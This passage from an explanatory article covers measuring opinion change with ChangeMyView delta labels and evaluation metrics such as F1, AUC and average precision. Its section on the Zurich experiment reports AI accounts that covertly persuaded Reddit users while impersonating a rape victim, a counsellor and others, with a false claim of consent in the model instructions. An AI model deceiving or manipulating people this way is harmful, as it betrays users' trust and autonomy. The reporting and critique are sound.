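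These labels have advantages over ratings. The posters aren't paid, they chose the topic, and they credit a particular comment. Several people usually try to change the same poster's view, so researchers can compare comments that persuaded the poster with comments that didn't.

Some evidence also suggests that deltas reflect more than politeness. Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, followed posters' activity in 51 political and social communities for a year before and after their post. They found, for example, that users were roughly 20% more likely to leave a community of Donald Trump's supporters after reporting an opinion change. The study is observational, so the delta and the departure may both result from a change already under way.

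The main weakness of the delta is that each poster sets their own cut-off for awarding one. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish full reversals, where the poster abandons the view, from modifications, where they qualify it, and concessions, where they admit a good point but keep the view. Posters can give a delta for a partial change, so it's impossible to tell from a delta alone which of these happened. On a 100-point scale, one poster's delta might correspond to a shift of 5 points and another's to a shift of 60.

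A missing delta is even harder to interpret. Freeborn and colleagues think the signal almost certainly understates small shifts. Some posters may change their minds without saying so. In a blog post about the 2016 data, Tan writes that people often change their minds slowly and subtly over years, so it is hard to identify when or why they did. Without a delta, a comment that started such a change would count as a failure.

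Timing affects the labels too. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Early entry also helped people who were new to the forum, so the effect isn't only because experienced users arrive first. A late reply with a good argument may still fail because the poster has stopped reading or has already changed their mind.

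The people who give deltas are not typical of the public, or even of Reddit. They have volunteered to have a view challenged, and Freeborn and colleagues note that they are fluent in English and that polarising political topics and non-Western issues are under-represented. Petruzzellis and colleagues compared ChangeMyView users with users of AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. The ChangeMyView users took part in an average of 107 communities, compared with 46 for AskReddit users, and wrote almost four times as many comments. The two groups differed less in their interests. Political and social communities received 14.5% of ChangeMyView users' comments and 12.5% of AskReddit users' comments.

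A predictor that does well on deltas has therefore learnt what makes very active, unusually open-minded people announce a change of view in public. It may do worse on voters who haven't asked anyone to challenge their views.

### The original prediction tasks

Tan and colleagues collected more than 20,000 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 and defined two prediction tasks. The first is to identify which of two attempts to change the same poster's view succeeded, as marked by a delta.

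For each success, the researchers chose the failure from the same discussion whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity as the number of distinct words that appear in both replies divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring very common words such as "the". Replies with similar vocabulary probably make similar points, so the comparison depends more on how the challengers argued than on what they argued.

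They also tried to remove misleading failures. They dropped pairs in which an opening reply had fewer than 50 words, because some short replies only ask for clarification. They required at least ten challengers and at least three failed attempts before the poster's last comment, so the poster was more likely to have read enough of the counterarguments. These rules left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 later pairs for testing.

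A bag-of-words model, which used only the frequency of each word in the replies, picked the successful reply in 59.6% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor that compared the words in the reply with those in the original post reached 65.1%. Successful replies tended to use similar function words to the post, such as "the" and "of", but different content words, which suggests that they introduced something new.

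Word count was a surprisingly strong baseline. A predictor that used only text length was right about 60% of the time for opening replies and 66% when it counted all of a challenger's replies in the exchange. To check whether length alone explained the results, the researchers cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. This necessarily reduced the length baseline to 50%, but the vocabulary comparison did almost as well as before.

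Later work on these pairs hasn't produced much higher scores. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) tested several predictors on 800 held-out pairs. The features Tan's team designed by hand reached 63.75%, reply length alone reached 59.25%, and a language model that simply picked the likely winner reached 56.94%. A predictor based on 29 features that language models helped discover, such as concrete illustrations, reached 62.63%.

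Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, showed five models both replies together. The models tended to choose the second reply regardless of its content. The team then had the models rate each reply separately from 1 to 10, and the higher-rated reply was the correct choice between 53.8% and 56.7% of the time. The models in these two studies are less capable than the best current ones, so a newer model might do better.

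Unreliable labels also limit how well any predictor can do. For example, if the better argument won in 60% of pairs and chance decided the other 40%, a perfect judge of arguments would pick the winner 80% of the time. Nobody knows the real proportion, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 65% and 100% a better model could close.

The second task is to predict from the original post alone whether anyone will change the poster's view. Tan and colleagues found that about 70% of posters in the discussions they studied gave no delta, even though they had invited the challenge. The team kept this imbalance instead of pairing successes with failures. They used 10,743 posts for training and 1,529 later ones for testing. Every post had at least ten challengers and at least one reply from the poster.

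The best predictor had an AUC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In a small pilot study, people who were shown two posts and asked which poster was open to persuasion also did no better than chance, choosing correctly half the time. The language of the posts gave some weak clues. Posters who wrote "I" were more likely to change their view than those who wrote "we", and calmer language was also a sign of openness.

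This task should be harder than choosing between two replies, because the predictor has to compare people with different opinions without access to the arguments they are about to read.

### Several base rates from one forum

A delta marks a single comment, but researchers can label either whole discussions or individual comments. A discussion is positive if it contains at least one delta. If researchers label individual comments, most are negative, even in discussions that changed the poster's mind.

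Deltas can be rare per reply but common per discussion, because a discussion can contain many replies. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a University of Zurich study, counted a direct reply to a post as successful if it led to a delta anywhere in the thread below it, and found that 2.7% of human replies succeeded. If each reply had that chance independently of the others, a post with 13 replies would have a 30% chance of at least one delta, and a post with 23 replies would have a 47% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real replies aren't independent when some posters are much easier to persuade than others.

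| What counts as one case | Which cases the researchers kept | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| A whole discussion (Tan and colleagues) | Discussions with at least 10 replies from challengers and one from the poster | about 30% |
| A whole discussion (Petruzzellis and colleagues) | Posts on political and social topics | 47% |
| A direct reply and the thread below it (*Can AI Change Your View?*) | Human replies | 2.7% |
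| A single comment (Park and colleagues) | Posts with at least one successful and one unsuccessful comment | 6.7% |
| One of two paired replies (Chen and colleagues) | Each successful reply and one failure from the same discussion | 50% |

Counting every comment gives the lowest rate. In Tan and colleagues' data, posters who gave any deltas gave 1.5 on average. If 30% of posters gave deltas, that makes 0.45 deltas per discussion. The average discussion had about 60 comments, so fewer than 1% of comments would have earned a delta. This estimate is rough because the 60 comments include the poster's own and the 30% comes from busier discussions.

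Leaving out some posts can raise the rate without changing the unit, as happened when Park and colleagues excluded posts without a delta. If 2.7% of all replies succeed and 30% to 47% of posts contain a successful reply, excluding the other posts raises the rate to between 6% and 9%, assuming all posts have about the same number of replies. Their 6.7% is within that range, although they counted comments somewhat differently.

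The label also depends on the rule for assigning credit. Chen and colleagues counted a success only if the poster gave the delta directly to the opening reply, and excluded deltas that came after more discussion. This makes the label a cleaner measure of one message's effect, but it also removes people who needed a second argument. The Zurich rule counts those people as successes.

Even with paired replies, the form of the question matters. Tan's predictors were given both replies and told that exactly one had succeeded. Chen and colleagues showed their models one reply at a time, so a model could answer "yes" to both. Neither form resembles an evaluator's search for persuasive messages among a few hundred new ones, because the evaluator wouldn't know in advance how many there were.

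These base rates measure different things about the same forum, so none of them is the true one. That difference alone can make a score from one data set look much better or worse than a score from another.

### The University of Zurich experiment

*Can AI Change Your View?* used deltas to measure how persuasive AI replies were, rather than how well a model predicts view changes. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich team used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts on ChangeMyView. The posters didn't know they were in an experiment or that an AI had written the replies.

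The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their Reddit history. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the result for harmful content before an account posted it.

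Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, compared with 16.8% for generic replies, 9.0% for replies from the specially trained model and 2.7% for human replies. The personalised replies also had a higher success rate than 99% of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year.

The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to receive a human reply, so the human figure doesn't come from a control group. It includes hurried and late replies, whereas the AI usually answered within about 15 minutes, and early challengers tend to do better. The team reports that the AI still had an advantage after they controlled for timing. Some differences favoured the humans, who could choose posts on subjects they knew about.

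The results also leave out 583 posts that were later deleted, more than half of the total. If posters who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the published rates are too high. In a rough worst case, where the three groups were the same size and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's overall success rate would fall from about 15% to 6.6%, still more than twice the human figure. The AI was probably more persuasive than the average commenter, but the claim that it succeeded at three to six times the human rate is much less certain.

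A poster can award a delta without giving up their opinion, so an 18% success rate doesn't mean that 18% of posters gave up theirs. In the researchers' example, someone who wants higher pay for teachers of high-demand subjects thanks a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, and awards a delta. The poster might still favour the policy.

The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Besides the ethical problem, this makes the results harder to interpret, because an invented experience may have persuaded people when the argument alone would not have. The instructions to the models also included the false claim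 that the users had given informed consent, as The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. The moderators objected that the researchers hadn't asked them first and had manipulated users instead of observing them. They contrasted this with OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

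The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the question was important enough to justify it and that telling users would have made the study unworkable. This is a reason not to tell posters which replies came from an AI, but a much weaker reason not to consult the moderators, who have helped with many other studies.

The university's ethics commission had approved the study. After investigating the complaint, it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It judged the risks minimal, however, and at first declined to block publication, saying that doing so would be disproportionate to the value of the findings. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment wrong "on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. It also promised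 a stricter review that would include coordinating with online communities before such experiments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

The experiment also affects the forum as a source of labels. The AI accounts wrote 1,783 comments, by The Decoder's count, and the researchers say that no user raised the suspicion that an AI had written them. The moderators have published a list of the accounts, so other researchers can remove those comments from their data. They can't do the same for undisclosed bots, so language models may have written some of the successful "human" arguments in any recent collection of deltas.

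## How F1 behaves when few views change

Once every case has a yes-or-no label, researchers can count a predictor's true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives. F1 combines all of these except the true negatives into one score between 0 and 1.

### From precision and recall to F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which means the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals:

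F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Precision is TP / (TP + FP) and recall is TP / (TP + FN), so the formula simplifies to:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the earlier example with 1,000 replies, the predictor found 20 of the 50 view changes, missed 30 and wrongly flagged 95 other replies. Its F1 is 40 / (40 + 95 + 30), or 0.24.

The ordinary average of its precision (17%) and recall (40%) would be 0.29, which isn't very different from its F1. The choice of mean matters more when precision or recall is very low. A predictor that answers "yes" for all 1,000 replies has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. The ordinary average would be 0.53, which is high for a predictor that doesn't distinguish between replies, while F1 is only 0.10. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes F1 as especially useful for imbalanced data for this reason.

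F1 ignores true negatives, which also helps when positives are rare. Suppose researchers added 10,000 replies containing only "thanks", and the predictor correctly answered "no" to all of them. Its accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 98.9%, although it would be no better at recognising persuasive replies. Its F1 would stay at 0.24. A predictor that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero, despite its high accuracy.

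### A measure from information retrieval

F1 comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where researchers don't want to count the millions of irrelevant documents that a search didn't return as successes. In the "Evaluation" chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, van Rijsbergen (1979) compared the set of relevant documents with the set that the system retrieved. The measure E is the number of documents in only one of the two sets, divided by the sum of the sets' sizes, and F1 is 1 − E.

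In the example with 1,000 replies, the sets are the 50 real view changes and the 115 replies that the predictor flagged. The 30 missed changes and the 95 false positives each belong to only one set, so E is 125/165, or 0.76, and F1 is again 0.24.

Van Rijsbergen justified the harmonic mean by assuming that a user might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but would not make the same trade again. The harmonic mean fits this assumption, but Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) point out in *A Review of the F-Measure* that the geometric mean would too, and conclude that the choice seems arbitrary. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) quotes Van Rijsbergen's later remark that any measure of retrieval effectiveness "will be by necessity artificial".

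Chinchor (1992) proposed the measure in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* for a competition in extracting information from text, and it then spread through language processing. The name "F-measure" apparently came from confusion with a different function called F in van Rijsbergen's book, according to an account that Christen and colleagues cite.

### One predictor at four base rates

F1 depends on the base rate as well as on the predictor. Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. As shares of all cases, the true positives are bR, the false negatives are b(1 − R) and the false positives are (1 − b)F. Substituting these into the formula for F1 gives:

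F1 = 2bR / (bR + (1 − b)F + b)

A predictor that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 1, so the formula reduces to:

always-yes baseline = 2b / (1 + b)

The table applies both formulas to a predictor with a recall of 0.4 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the same as in the example with 1,000 replies.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 of the predictor | Always-yes baseline |
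|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 6.7% | 22% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The predictor finds the same share of view changes in every row and wrongly flags the same share of the other cases. Its F1 falls from 0.53 to 0.07 only because its precision drops as view changes become rarer.

As the base rate falls, the predictor's F1 falls but improves relative to the baseline of always answering "yes". At a base rate of 50%, the predictor's F1 is lower than the baseline's. At 6.7%, it is more than twice the baseline's, and at 1%, more than three times. The two scores are equal when the base rate b = (R − F) / (1 − F), where R is recall and F is the false positive rate. For this predictor, that base rate is one third.

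An F1 score therefore means little without the base rate. Across the data sets described earlier, always answering "yes" gives an F1 ranging from 0.05, for human replies in the University of Zurich study, to 0.67, for Chen and colleagues' paired replies. It gives 0.46 for Tan and colleagues' whole discussions, about 30% of which contain a delta. An F1 of 0.4 would be excellent on the Zurich data but worse than always answering "yes" on the other two data sets.

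Researchers sometimes compare a predictor with random guessing instead, but this is an easier test than comparing it with always answering "yes". If a predictor answers "yes" at random to a share q of cases, its precision is the base rate b and its recall is q, so its F1 is 2bq / (b + q). With a coin toss and a base rate of 50%, this is 0.50. The predictor in the table scores 0.53, which is better than the coin toss but worse than the 0.67 from always answering "yes". *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) reports simulations of random predictions in which the average F1 was below 0.1 when 5% of cases were positive, consistent with the 0.09 that the formula gives for a coin toss.

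The table assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes. This is reasonable if researchers change the base rate by discarding unsuccessful replies at random. It is less reasonable if they choose which ones to keep, as Tan and colleagues did when they paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one that used similar words. Such pairs are probably harder to tell apart, so the false positive rate would be higher.

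Van Rijsbergen warned against comparing search systems across collections with different shares of relevant documents, because the scores could show which system satisfied its users more but not which was better at retrieval. The same applies to predictors. Someone reading flagged replies is better off with a precision of 80% than with 4%, even if the predictor is equally good at telling replies apart in both cases.

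### The cut-off that gives the highest F1

At a base rate of 50%, the predictor in the table is right in 65% of cases, compared with 50% for always answering "yes", so it can clearly distinguish some persuasive replies from unpersuasive ones. Its F1 is lower than that of always answering "yes" because it answers "yes" in only a quarter of cases, when half are view changes. If it gives probabilities, a lower cut-off might raise its F1 without any change to the predictor.

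Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out which cut-off gives the highest F1. Their simplest result applies when predicted probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of the cases given a probability of 0.3 are positive. The best cut-off is then half the highest F1 the predictor can achieve.

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of "yes" answers plus the number of real view changes. If a reply has probability p of changing the poster's view, switching its answer from "no" to "yes" adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. The switch raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, which means p must be more than half the current F1.

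For example, a calibrated predictor might sort 1,000 replies into three groups (invented figures):

| Predicted probability | Replies | View changes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 |
| 2% | 850 | 17 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, only the 50 replies at 60% count as "yes", and F1 is 60/127, or 0.47. The replies at 30% are above half of this F1 (0.24), so counting them as "yes" too raises F1 to 120/227, or 0.53. The replies at 2% are far below half of the new F1 (0.26), so the cut-off should not be lowered to include them. Counting every reply as "yes" would reduce F1 to 0.14.

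Lowering the cut-off here adds 30 true positives and 70 false positives, which reduces accuracy from 93.3% to 89.3%. The best cut-off for F1 therefore means predicting "yes" for many replies that will probably fail. Since F1 can't exceed 1, its best cut-off can't exceed 0.5 when probabilities are calibrated, and it is usually much lower when view changes are rare. Freeborn and colleagues' study used a cut-off of 0.5, which is best for accuracy but usually too high for F1.

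*Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) states the rule without the "half". It proves that the best cut-off equals the best score, but its score has a maximum of 1/2 instead of 1, so the two results agree.

The choice of cut-off can greatly affect F1. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) compares several predictors on a simulated data set with rare positives. The best F1 without adjusting the cut-off was 58.0%, but two predictors reached 67.5% with adjustment, the highest score possible on that data. A gap of several points between two published F1 scores may therefore mean only that one team adjusted its cut-off and the other didn't.

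Lipton and colleagues prove that a predictor with no information about individual replies gets its highest expected F1 by always answering "yes", however rare the positives are. This strange result follows from the rule when the predictor is calibrated, because it then gives every reply the same probability, the base rate b. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), and the cut-off is half of this, b / (1 + b). That is slightly less than b, so every reply is just above the cut-off.

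They also found this behaviour in practice. Their system assigned medical articles labels from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms, and they chose a separate cut-off for each label to maximise the average F1 over labels. The system had almost no useful information about some rare labels, and the cut-offs for these were so low that it applied several of them, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. Similarly, a team that adjusts a weak predictor of view changes to get the highest F1 may end up flagging nearly every message, which doesn't help an evaluator who can read only a few.

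Researchers usually choose the cut-off by trying different values on a sample, which can lead them to set it too high. A very high cut-off might flag only one reply, and if that reply happens to be a view change, F1 can be higher than for always answering "yes". Lipton and colleagues show that this can mislead researchers when the sample is smaller than about (1 − b) / b² cases, which is roughly 200 cases at a base rate b of 6.7% and 10,000 at 1%. Their calculation is for an uninformed predictor, but they say the problem is more general. Teams studying rare view changes therefore need large samples to choose a cut-off and separate data to test it.

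### Three scores that papers call F1

So far, F1 has meant the score for view changes, calculated over all replies together. Researchers can also calculate F1 with "no change" as the positive class. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores. If the replies are grouped by post, researchers can instead calculate F1 for each post and average over posts.

These scores can each favour a different predictor. Suppose a large post has 30 replies, 6 of which changed the poster's view, and a small post has 10 replies, 1 of which did. Three invented predictors give these results:

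| Predictor | Large post | Small post | F1 for view changes | Macro-F1 | F1 averaged over posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 found, 8 false positives | 0 found, 0 false positives | **0.57** | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 found, 0 false positives | 0 found, 1 false positive | 0.55 | **0.74** | 0.33 |
| C | 1 found, 2 false positives | 1 found, 0 false positives | 0.36 | 0.63 | **0.61** |

Predictor A has the highest F1 for view changes because it finds six of the seven. B makes five mistakes, compared with nine for A, and macro-F1 gives more weight to its correct "no" answers. C misses five of the six changes in the large post, but its perfect result on the small post counts for half its average.

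Averaging F1 over posts suits a system that must find a good reply for each poster. But a post's F1 is unstable when the post has only one or two view changes, because a single answer can move the score from 0 to 1. Averaging also requires a rule for posts with no view changes, where F1 is zero if the predictor flags anything and undefined if it flags nothing. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only posts with at least one successful reply.

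*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) collects the reasons papers give for choosing macro-F1. Many papers state little more than that the classes are imbalanced, or that macro-F1 gives them equal weight. Opitz shows that it doesn't strictly treat classes equally, because the score for each class still depends on how common the other one is. The predictor with a recall of 0.4 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has a macro-F1 of 0.63 at a base rate of 50% and 0.51 at 1%. This drop is much smaller than the drop in F1 from 0.53 to 0.07, but always answering "no" at a base rate of 1% gives a macro-F1 of 0.50. A macro-F1 of about 0.5 is therefore no evidence that a predictor can find rare view changes.

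Papers use "macro-F1" for two different formulas. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some papers average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by up to 0.5. In one of their examples, about 1% of cases are positive and the predictor answers "yes" to almost everything, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.02 by the first formula and 0.50 by the second. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula because the second can give misleadingly high scores to predictors that strongly favour one answer.

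Some authors also use "macro" for an average over test items. *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (2011) uses it both for an average over labels and for an average over documents, the equivalent of posts here. Methods also vary in cross-validation, where researchers divide the data into parts and test on each part in turn. They can average the parts' F1 scores or calculate one F1 score from all the predictions combined. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* reports an informal survey of dozens of articles, most of which didn't say how they had calculated F1. It also warns that some common choices bias the result.

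Papers could prevent much of this confusion by naming the class and the averaging method. OpenML's *f_measure* entry, for example, states that the score is defined only for a specific class and should include that class's name.

### Objections to F1

The most common objection to F1 is that it ignores true negatives. Christen and colleagues compare two predictors on 1,000 cases, of which 300 are positive. The first correctly rejects 600 of the 700 negative cases and the second rejects 688. Both have an F1 of 0.77 because the first also finds more of the positives. In cancer screening, the first would wrongly flag 100 healthy people and the second 12.

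F1 counts those false alarms, but relative to the number of true positives rather than the number of healthy people. On a single data set, the number of true negatives follows from the number of false positives, so F1 still reflects true negatives indirectly. The objection matters more when researchers compare data sets, or when a correct "no" is valuable in itself. For example, if a forum used a predictor to remove manipulative messages, its users would care how many harmless messages stayed up.

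*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) gives an example of how F1 can encourage guessing when positives are common. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time. A system that always labels it a noun has 100% recall and 90% precision, so its F1 for nouns is about 0.95. Powers reports that developers of language software raised their F1 scores by replacing proper statistical methods with guesses of this kind. A paper on persuasion would have the same problem if it reported F1 for unchanged views. If 5% of views changed, a model that always predicted no change would score 0.97.

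Another objection is that the F1 formula gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, even when one does more harm in practice. Van Rijsbergen's general measure has a parameter, β, for users who consider recall β times as important as precision, and F1 is the version with β = 1. With β = 2, the score of the predictor in the example with 1,000 replies rises from 0.24 to 0.32, because its recall is better than its precision. With β = 0.5, which might suit a campaign that pays for every message it sends, the score falls to 0.20.

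Christen and colleagues don't think choosing β is enough. They show that F1 also equals an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall, where recall's weight is the number of real positives divided by the sum of real positives and "yes" answers. With 50 view changes and 115 "yes" answers, recall's weight is 30%. With only 25 "yes" answers, it would be 67%. They argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem, not on the predictor under test. A defender of the harmonic mean can reply that its formula is the same for every predictor, and that the weights vary only because Christen and colleagues rewrote it as a different kind of average.

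One proposed remedy that both sides could accept is to set each predictor's cut-off so that it flags exactly as many cases as there are real positives. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, so the weighting of precision against recall no longer matters. This requires predictors that give scores, not just answers.

Critics of F1 still accept it for some purposes. Powers calls it "not unreasonable" if only one class matters, and Christen and colleagues would use it when mistakes on the other class are irrelevant. Searching a large set of messages for the few that change minds nearly meets these conditions, since it resembles the document searches for which van Rijsbergen designed the measure. F1 is also convenient when a competition or a development team needs a single number to choose a winner. It is a poor choice when wrongly flagging a message causes serious harm, or when a user needs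 to know how likely a particular message is to change someone's mind.

Lipton and colleagues note that reporting precision and recall separately is more informative than reporting F1 alone. Christen and colleagues recommend reporting all three, because a predictor with a precision of 94% and a recall of 65% can have the same F1 as one with a precision of 65% and a recall of 93%. If a paper reports precision (P), recall (R) and the base rate (b), readers can calculate the false positive rate, which is bR(1 − P) / ((1 − b)P), and use it to estimate the F1 that the same predictor would have at the base rate they expect in their own data.

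## Scores that do not depend on one cut-off

F1 scores a predictor at a single cut-off, so a badly chosen cut-off can make a good predictor look poor. If the predictor gives each reply a number, researchers can use AUC or average precision to score how well those numbers rank the replies. The Brier score measures how accurate the numbers are as probabilities.

### An ROC curve from eight replies

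In this invented example, a predictor scores eight replies, three of which changed the poster's view. Each row of the table shows the result of setting the cut-off just below one reply's score, so that this reply and all those above it count as "yes".

| Score | View changed? | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | no | 33% | 20% | 50% |
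| 0.7 | yes | 67% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.6 | no | 67% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.4 | no | 67% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.3 | yes | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.2 | no | 100% | 80% | 43% |
| 0.1 | no | 100% | 100% | 38% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall (vertical) against the false positive rate (horizontal) at every cut-off. According to the University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification*, the curves were first used in the Second World War to assess how well radio operators told real radar signals from noise.

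The curve starts at the bottom left, where the cut-off is so high that the predictor flags nothing. As the cut-off falls, each view change flagged moves the curve up by a third, and each unsuccessful reply flagged moves it right by a fifth. A perfect predictor's curve would go straight up and then straight right. Random scores would give a curve close to the diagonal, because any cut-off would flag about the same share of both kinds of reply.

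AUC is the area under the curve. Each step to the right adds a column 0.2 wide and as high as the recall at that point, so the area is 0.2 × (1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1), or 0.73.

The height of each column is the share of view changes that scored above that unsuccessful reply. We can therefore get the same number by pairing every view change with every unsuccessful reply and finding the share of pairs in which the view change scored higher. The view change at 0.9 scored above all five unsuccessful replies, the one at 0.7 above four, and the one at 0.3 above two. That makes 11 of the 3 × 5 = 15 pairs, or 0.73. A tied pair counts as half, so a predictor that gives every reply the same score has an AUC of 0.5.

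Replacing each unsuccessful reply with ten copies lowers the base rate from 37.5% to 5.7% (3 of 53). The AUC is still 0.73, because 110 of the 150 pairs are in the right order. Each cut-off produces ten times as many false positives among ten times as many unsuccessful replies, so the false positive rate and the whole curve stay the same.

### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all eight by ten wouldn't change it. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the predictor would then predict "no" for every reply and have an F1 of zero. A high AUC therefore shows that a good cut-off may exist, but the team still has to find it.

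AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms come with each true find. In the table, a cut-off just below 0.7 finds two view changes and raises one false alarm. If each unsuccessful reply appeared ten times, the curve would be the same, but that cut-off would raise ten false alarms. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give a larger example in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, one point on their simulated curve represents 500 true positives and 160 false positives. With 10,000 negatives, the same point represents 1,600 false positives, so precision falls from 76% to 24%.

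For this reason, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUC for applications that must limit false alarms. Its own measure is based on the recall a predictor can achieve while keeping false alarms below a given share of flagged cases.

### Why a bare "yes" or "no" is not enough

A predictor that answers only "yes" or "no" has one recall and one false positive rate, so its ROC curve has a single point between the two corners. Software will still report an AUC for it. Most programs join the point to the corners with straight lines, and the area is then the average of recall and the true negative rate:

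AUC = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

For the earlier predictor with a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%, this gives 0.65. Counting pairs gives the same result. The predictor labels the view change "yes" and the unsuccessful reply "no" in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of pairs. It gives both replies the same label in 58% of pairs, and counting each of these as half adds 29%, for a total of 65%.

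*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) shows that AUC also depends on how the software treats ties. On one small set of yes-or-no predictions, common tools in R, Python, SAS and Stata returned an AUC of 0.604. Another Stata command returned 0.364 for the same data because it gave no credit for ties.

Muschelli objects that the straight lines suggest combinations of recall and false positive rate that the predictor doesn't produce. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, note that a user can reach any point on such a line by tossing a weighted coin. For example, ignoring a random half of the "yes" answers would halve recall to 20% and the false positive rate to 5%. However, few evaluators would want to discard flagged messages at random.

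Reducing scores to yes-or-no answers usually lowers the AUC as well. If the predictor in the table reported only whether each score was above 0.5, its AUC would fall from 0.73 to 0.63. Comparing one model's answers with another's scores is therefore unfair to the first model.

Language models can usually provide scores. Before writing a word, a model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers can use the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score, even if the model prints only one of them. If the developer doesn't make these probabilities available, researchers can ask the model for a rating, as Freeborn and colleagues did with their scale from 1 to 10. Ten possible ratings allow only nine useful cut-offs, and a model that rates nearly everything 7 or 8 will produce many ties.

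### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve uses the same cut-offs but plots precision against recall. For the eight replies, precision starts at 100%, falls to 50% with the first false alarm, rises to 67% with the second view change, and continues to rise and fall until it ends at 38%.

Average precision summarises the curve by averaging the precision at each cut-off, weighted by how much recall rose there. If no scores are tied, this is the mean of the precision at each view change. For the eight replies, it is (100% + 67% + 50%) / 3, or 0.72.

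The chance level of average precision is the base rate. If the scores are random, the replies above any cut-off are a random sample, so their share of view changes is on average the base rate. In a large data set, the precision-recall curve is then roughly a flat line at that height. An average precision of 0.3 would be below the chance level of 0.5 for Chen and colleagues' paired replies, but more than four times the chance level of 0.067 in Park and colleagues' data.

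With ten copies of each unsuccessful reply, the precision at the three view changes is 100%, 17% and 9%. Average precision drops from 0.72 to 0.42, although the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

Dividing by the base rate does not correct for this. For the same predictor, the result would be 1.9 before the copying and 7.4 after it. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried dividing by the base rate, subtracting it, and rescaling the score so that chance was 0 and perfection was 1. None of these worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each predictor's curve.

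Papers also calculate the area under the precision-recall curve in different ways. Joining distant points with straight lines can greatly overstate the area, because precision tends to fall steeply from a high initial value and then level off. Davis and Goadrich describe a curve built from a single point with perfect precision and 2% recall, on data with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, while the correct method gives 0.031. Average precision avoids this problem because it uses only the predictor's actual cut-offs.

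### An example from group conversations

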